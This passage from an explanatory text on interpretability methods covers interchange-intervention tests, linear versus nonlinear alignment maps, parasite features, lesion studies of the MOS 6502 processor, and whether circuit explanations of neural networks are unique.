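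The second experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models again had to complete a sentence with the right name, as in "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The hypothesised algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named.

| Model | Can it do the task? | Alignment map | Interchange-intervention accuracy |
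|---|---|---|---|
| All sizes, untrained | No | Nonlinear | About 100% |
| 410 million parameters, fully trained | Yes | Nonlinear | About 100% |
| 410 million parameters, fully trained | Yes | Linear | Nearly 100% |

An untrained model has learned nothing about who gives what to whom, but its activity still contains information about the words in its input. The nonlinear map can use this information to compute the order of the names and then produce activity that leads to the required answer. A perfect score with a map this powerful therefore doesn't show that the model learned the algorithm.

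In the trained version of the small network, the linear map scored much lower in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggested where the network held the relevant variables. The nonlinear map also hid this difference, because its scores were close to perfect in every layer.

### Restricting the map

The simplest response is to allow only linear maps. As the largest Pythia model learned the task, the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's performance. This makes a linear map seem like the better guide. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they can't justify it formally. The linear map's score was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even this map may have learned some of the task itself.

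Whether the restriction to linear maps is reasonable depends on how networks store information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case in which a pretrained large language model stored a causal variable nonlinearly. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do provide such a case, and a model trained on the board game Othello provides a disputed one. Sutter and colleagues give more weight to the evidence for nonlinear storage. If they are right, a linear search will miss some real variables, so a low score with a linear map is weaker evidence against a hypothesis than it may seem.

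*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) imposes a stricter limit. The maps in its definition of a representation must be linear and can't lengthen any vector, so they can't amplify a faint trace of information into a strong signal.

Testing the map on different material is another safeguard. The nonlinear maps in the experiment with names worked on new sentences, but when Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its score was low. The map had apparently learned something about particular names rather than a general rule about their order. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network also helps, much as a control task does for a probe. If the untrained copy scores equally well, the score provides little evidence about what training produced.

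With linear maps, a network can also pass a test for a step that it doesn't take. Suppose three units hold x, y and z, which are 1, 2 and 3 for the base input, and the output adds them in a single step. An intervention on a rotated coordinate raises x + y from 3 to 11 by adding 4 to each of the first two units, giving 5, 6 and 3. The network then outputs 14, so it passes the test for (x + y) + z although it has no separate stage for adding x and y. Its output depends on x and y only through their sum, but this doesn't imply that any part of the network computes that sum first.

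For this reason, the location of a variable matters as well as whether swaps give the right answers. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree under intervention without this showing where the network represents each variable. A stricter definition, constructive causal abstraction, assigns each variable in the algorithm a separate group of variables in the network. But if those groups consist of coordinates created by a map, the result still depends on the map.

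### Connections that the map creates

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe how linear maps can produce a false result. They imagine a language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They then add a unit that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect what the model writes.

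Suppose this gender unit is at −2 for "man" and +2 for "woman". A second unit is at −1 for singular subjects, and the model writes "are" whenever the second unit is above zero. To test the absurd hypothesis that the model writes "is" after "man" and "are" after "woman", the researcher uses a map with a coordinate that combines the two units equally.

| | Gender unit | Number unit | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
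| Base: "The man next to the counter" | −2 | −1 | is |
| Source: "The woman next to the counter" | +2 | −1 | is |
| Base after the swap | 0 | +1 | are |

The combined coordinate is −3 for the base and +1 for the source. To make up the difference of 4, the swap raises each unit by 2, which pushes the number unit above zero. The verb changes as the hypothesis predicts, but only because the map connects a unit that distinguishes the inputs to one that controls the output. The researchers call such a combination a parasite feature.

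The inert unit is artificial, but trained models often contain directions that distinguish inputs and have no clear role in the output. *Parasite Features* reports that distributed alignment search found parasite features in trained models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. The maps were linear and only slightly more flexible than rotations. Forbidding maps that lengthen vectors would not remove the problem, because the combined coordinate in the example comes from a rotation, which preserves length.

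The model's ordinary behaviour exposes the false connection in this example, because the model writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter", where the supposed rule requires "are". Swapping activity between two sentences about women would also leave "is" in place, which again contradicts the rule. A test that included only pairs of sentences about people of different genders would miss this second contradiction.

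Amnesic probing, which here means deleting the information about gender, would also help. The model's choice of verb wouldn't change, which would suggest that the model doesn't normally use gender to choose the verb. In a real model, researchers would have to rule out self-repair, where other components compensate for the deletion, before concluding that the model doesn't use the feature.

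## Does the combined evidence single out one explanation?

An explanation that passes every test may have rivals that would pass too. It is identifiable only if the evidence and the stated criteria rule out every other candidate. Nobody already knows the correct explanation for a brain or a trained network, so researchers may not notice when their methods lead them to the wrong one. They can test the methods on a machine that engineers already understand.

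### A microprocessor studied like a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, did this with the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. Another team had photographed the chip, mapped its 3,510 transistors and built a simulation accurate enough to run video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three kinds of behaviour. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the simulated chip could still draw each game's first frame.

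| Effect of the lesion | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| No game fails | About 1,565 |

Each transistor in the chip belongs to a simple circuit, such as one that adds two binary digits. Suppose a transistor matters only for subtraction, and of the games tested, only Donkey Kong subtracts anything before its first frame. Damaging the transistor would then stop only that game, but it would also stop any untested game that started with a subtraction. The dissociation correctly shows that the games depend on different parts, but it doesn't justify calling the part a Donkey Kong transistor.

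Recordings of the chip's activity were also misleading:

- Some transistors switched on more often when the latest pixel had a particular brightness, much as some neurons respond to particular stimuli. Jonas and Kording knew that the five they displayed had no direct role in setting brightness.
- Average activity in different areas of the chip had rhythms like those of a brain, but these were by-products of the computation.
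- A method that tests whether past activity in one area helps to predict activity in another found some real connections. It also missed one, from the accumulator (which holds the results of arithmetic) to the registers (which hold other numbers).
- A program reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals. Some of these closely followed the chip's clock or its switching between reading and writing memory, but this revealed little about how the chip processes information.

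Jonas and Kording had complete data, so more recordings would not have helped. They think the lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. They also think that anyone who already suspected the chip had adders could have searched for them.

One objection is that a processor is a poor stand-in for a brain. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that neurons are slower than transistors, work in parallel and have far more inputs, and that brains evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip. They reply that brains also have rhythms and parts whose function can change, so there is little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains.

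The objection is a good reason not to apply the lesion counts to brains. Damage to any one of 44 per cent of the transistors stopped all three games, whereas brains usually tolerate the loss of a neuron. A processor is also a general-purpose machine. Donkey Kong and Space Invaders differ in the program on the cartridge, so the chip had no game-specific parts to find, while a brain may well have parts specialised for particular tasks. The chip doesn't have to resemble a brain to show that dissociations and selective responses can occur without such specialisation, but it can't show how often this happens in brains.

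### What patterns of deficit can reveal in principle

Glymour asked which architectures neuropsychologists could recover from patients' deficits if the usual assumptions held. He represents an architecture as a diagram in which one-way connections lead from inputs, through hidden components, to outputs. He assumes that:

- information never travels in a loop
- each ability is either normal or lost
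- all healthy people have the same architecture
- damage only removes components or connections
- a patient loses an ability if damage breaks any path that the ability normally uses
- every possible combination of damage eventually occurs in some patient.

Glymour compares six architectures for a system with two inputs and two outputs. If the inputs are heard and written words and the outputs are speech and writing, the system has four abilities: repeating a heard word, writing it down, reading a written word aloud, and copying it. In one architecture, each ability has its own route. In another, all four abilities share a single component. The other four architectures each add one private connection to the shared component, and one of the abilities needs both.

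| Abilities the patient has lost | Separate routes | Shared component | Shared component and a private connection for reading aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading aloud and repetition | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Only reading aloud | Possible | Impossible | Possible |
| Only dictation | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |

The researcher can solve this problem by always choosing the architecture that allows every pattern seen so far and as few others as possible. The researcher would choose the shared component after the first patient in the table, the private connection after the second and separate routes after the third. With enough patients, this rule settles on the right architecture. But the researcher can't be sure when that has happened, because the next patient might show a new pattern.

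Even under these assumptions, some architectures cannot be told apart. If the shared component were two components in a row, removing either would abolish all four abilities, just as removing a single component would. Two other researchers suggested that the whole diagram could be recovered if every component had a task of its own, but Glymour considers that assumption "extraordinarily optimistic".

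The prospects are much worse if damage can weaken a component without removing it, because resource artefacts then become possible. If reading aloud demands the most from the shared component, a partial injury can abolish only reading aloud, which is the pattern that had ruled out this architecture. Varying which ability demands the most would imitate each of the other private connections. Glymour therefore regards the problem as "hopeless" unless researchers have independent evidence of how much each ability demands from each component. He concludes that neuropsychological claims about architecture depend heavily on that evidence, not that neuropsychology is futile.

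Jeffrey Bub replied to Glymour that a different account of the relevant evidence avoids the sceptical conclusion. *Discovery Problem and Cognitive Neuropsychology*, which analyses their exchange, concludes that Glymour's argument needs modifying. Whoever is right, the two architectures in the example of the shared component would still produce the same patterns of deficit.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

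Researchers who study artificial networks can use more evidence than patterns of deficit. Méloux and colleagues asked whether full access to a network would leave only one explanation. They used networks small enough for a computer to list and test every candidate explanation. Each explanation had to state both the algorithm the network follows and where in the network each step takes place.

One network learned the function "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It had two hidden layers of three units each. Several algorithms compute this function, including these two:

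| Inputs P and Q | Algorithm 1: "P or Q" | Algorithm 1: "P and Q" | Algorithm 2: "P but not Q" | Algorithm 2: "Q but not P" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Algorithm 1 outputs 1 if its first step gives 1 and its second gives 0. Algorithm 2 outputs 1 if either of its steps gives 1. The two algorithms always give the same output, but their steps are different.

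Méloux and colleagues tested two strategies. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right answers when everything else is removed, and then interpret it. They tried every possible circuit and found 85 that worked perfectly. For each one, they then looked for every way to assign logical operations to the units that was consistent with their activity, and found about 536 on average.

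A unit can have several interpretations because someone has to decide which activations count as 0 and which as 1. Suppose a unit with inputs P and Q has an activation of 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The unit computes "P or Q" if every activation above 0.3 counts as 1, and "P and Q" if only those above 0.7 do.

The second strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for sets of locations in the network that could hold its intermediate steps. A set passes if its interchange-intervention accuracy is perfect. The researchers tried only two algorithms on this network but found 159 sets that passed, including some for each algorithm. Together, the two strategies produced 45,702 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

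That number exaggerates the disagreement, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection. The task is also simple, with only four input combinations to get right, apart from some added noise. Training networks on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding functions beyond four did not reduce it further.

As the number of units in each hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first strategy, and fewer than 2 per cent did under the second. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the choice to one either.

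Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its small final layers, but found 3,209 circuits there that worked when given the activity from the earlier layers. Any of these circuits could be combined with the intact earlier layers, so a larger network and more complex data don't by themselves make the explanation unique.

### Alternatives in language models

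Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can test every subset of a small group of units. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this to follow up a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company. A model with 32 billion parameters had answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When Goodfire removed 18 hidden units, the model answered "Simba". Removing 18 random units had little effect, so the group mattered, but the demonstration didn't show whether all 18 were necessary or whether other units could have the same effect.

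Yavuz tested three smaller models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, on questions that require two steps. For example, to say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model has to identify Simba and then Scar. Yavuz selected 12 hidden units for each question and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the activations of 12 random units never had this effect.

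Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The smallest subset that could change the answer had between one and eight units. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no units in common could each change it. These alternatives were more common when the right answer had a smaller lead over the intermediate answer.

| Lead of the right answer | Cases | Cases with non-overlapping alternatives |
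|---|---|---|
| Less than 4 logits | 15 | 13 |
| 4 logits or more | 13 | 4 |

Yavuz describes this comparison as exploratory because the cut-off of 4 was based on the results for one of the models. The cases also involve different questions and models, as well as different levels of confidence.

We should expect confidence to have some effect through arithmetic alone. Suppose each of the 12 units can reduce the right answer's lead by 1 logit. If the lead is 3.5, any four units can reverse it, so the 12 units contain three non-overlapping sets that work. If the lead is 7.5, it takes eight units, and any two sets of eight must share at least four. The units are organised the same way in both cases, so a set may look unique only because the model is confident. There may also be alternatives outside the 12 selected units, which the experiment couldn't detect.

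*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a language model can contain several circuits with little overlap that all preserve the same behaviour, provided that the right answer leads by enough to absorb small differences between them. Such circuits exist because different contributions can add up to nearly the same total, as 5 + 1 and 4 + 2 do. This result is compatible with the earlier one about confidence, despite seeming to be its opposite, because the two concern different tests. When a model is confident, it is easier for different sets of components to preserve the answer, but harder for different sets to reverse it.

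### Circuits from different analysts

Researchers also have to choose how to search for a circuit. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven of these choices to see how much the result depends on them, using GPT-2 small and the familiar task of completing a sentence with the right name. The choices were the search method, the ablation method, the altered text used for comparison, the measure of performance, the rule for how much to include in the circuit, the wording of the prompts, and the random seed that selected the prompts. Every option came from published work. One search method crashed, leaving 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit.

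A program then converted each circuit into a short statement about whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers, and on few or many components. Mahale calculated how often two analyses led to different statements:

flip rate = pairs of analyses with different statements / all pairs of analyses

For example, if six of ten analyses point to early layers and four to late ones, 24 of the 45 pairs disagree, a flip rate of 53 per cent. In the study, the flip rate was 73.2 per cent. The most common statement, from 41 per cent of the analyses, was that the behaviour depends on many components, mainly in early layers. The next most common, from 28 per cent, was that it depends on few components, mainly in late layers.

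The circuits themselves had little in common. In the median pair, 4 per cent of the connections found in either circuit appeared in both. For two circuits with 200 connections each, that would be about 15 shared connections.

Much of the disagreement was about circuit size. Fixing the performance measure, the most influential of the seven choices, reduced the flip rate only to 59.4 per cent. Comparing only circuits of the same size, and only by the layers they pointed to, reduced it to 27.1 per cent. The rate for random circuits of the same sizes was 38.2 per cent. The discovered circuits therefore contain some information about the model, but more than a quarter of the pairs still disagreed about where the behaviour comes from.

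Such disagreement might be harmless if the circuits are interchangeable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that structurally different circuits perform identical functions in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Mahale tested this possibility by checking whether pairs of circuits gave right answers to the same examples. They agreed on 60 per cent of examples, but even unrelated circuits agree on many. If two such circuits are each right 70 per cent of the time, both will be right on 49 per cent of examples and both wrong on 9 per cent, so they will agree on 58 per cent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

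kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.015 for Mahale's circuits, so the circuits were not interchangeable.

The study is better evidence that competent analysts can reach contradictory conclusions than that the model has many different mechanisms. A third of the circuits had only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections. Circuits of that size were right about half the time, no better than guessing between two names, so they are not rival explanations of how the model does the task. The largest circuits were right about 95 per cent of the time, and kappa stayed below 0.05 even for them, but this shows only that they made different mistakes. They may still have reached the right answers in the same way. The study also covers only one model and one task.

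### A narrower question can have one answer

Evidence can settle some claims about a mechanism even if it can't settle the full description. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many attention heads are enough to carry the answer in the name-completion task. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if its interchange-intervention accuracy was high enough.

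The researchers tested every pair of heads in GPT-2 small and in five models with the same design, trained from different random starting points. In GPT-2 small, the smallest sufficient set had three heads. In each of the other models, exactly one pair was sufficient. A unique answer is therefore possible, but it depends on the standard, because some of the five models needed three heads when the researchers required a success rate above 95 per cent.

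He and colleagues also worked out how many interventions it takes to establish a claim. If α is the acceptable probability of asserting a false claim, the average number is at least

log(1/α) / D

where D is the information that each intervention provides, on average, for distinguishing the actual mechanism from the most similar one that would make the claim false. With α = 0.05, log(1/α) is about 3. If D is 0.1, researchers need at least 30 interventions, and if D is 0.001, they need at least 3,000. If D is zero, no number is enough. This is the situation of a researcher who observes only the outputs of two systems that always give the same answers.

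The method certified 220 of 223 claims across seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Two of the models recalled facts with perfect accuracy, but one needed exactly two heads and the other exactly three. To show that a circuit has exactly two heads, researchers have to find a pair that works and show that no single head does. They don't have to show that only one pair works, so the size of a circuit can be identifiable even when its members are not.

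### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Researchers disagree about what to do when several explanations fit the combined evidence. Some want to know how the system actually works, so they think more work is needed to choose between the explanations. Others accept any explanation that predicts the system's behaviour and the effects of new interventions.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers should state what they are claiming and which alternatives the evidence can't exclude. Which explanations researchers can rule out depends on what they can do to a model, just as a magnetised and an unmagnetised iron filing look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Joshi and colleagues therefore ask for evidence that determines the answer to a stated question, not necessarily for a single complete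 description of the network.

Suppose researchers want to explain how a model refuses harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusals from a layer's activity, that layer contains information about refusal. If changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, the activity affects refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism. To show that, they would need to test alternative explanations that predict different results, and explain why the parts they left out don't matter.

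On the pragmatic view, we may not need a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues point to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because physicists can translate one formulation into the other, while two explanations that place the same step in different attention heads are not translations of each other.

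The two sides disagree less if the pragmatic standard includes predicting the results of new interventions. In the earlier case, either of two components, X and Y, is enough for a behaviour. An explanation that attributes the behaviour only to X and one that attributes it only to Y both predict the normal output, but each wrongly predicts that removing its component will abolish the behaviour. Someone who cares only about prediction would still have to replace both with the explanation that either component is enough. The two sides still disagree about explanations that make the same predictions for every intervention researchers can perform. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations by experiment, so anyone who wants the true mechanism has to rely on further assumptions, such as a preference for simplicity.

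The pragmatic standard is also harder to meet than it sounds. Joshi and colleagues cite a case in which a probe accurately detected a concept, but changing the activity it identified didn't reliably change the model's behaviour. In another, an ablation suppressed a behaviour on the test examples, but the circuit failed on different inputs. A pragmatic explanation must therefore correctly predict results for inputs and interventions not used to find it, and clearly state the conditions it covers. Joshi and colleagues argue that causal analysis is still useful because it can indicate when success will carry over to new conditions.

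The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. Mahale argues that evidence from circuits is suitable for this only if a second competent analyst would reach the same conclusion, and proposes that at least 80 per cent of defensible analyses should support the same statement. In the study, only 41 per cent supported the most common statement. For an audit, the analyses would not need to agree on the exact circuit. If nearly all of them had identified the late layers as important, an auditor who wanted to know only which layers mattered could have ignored their differences over individual connections.
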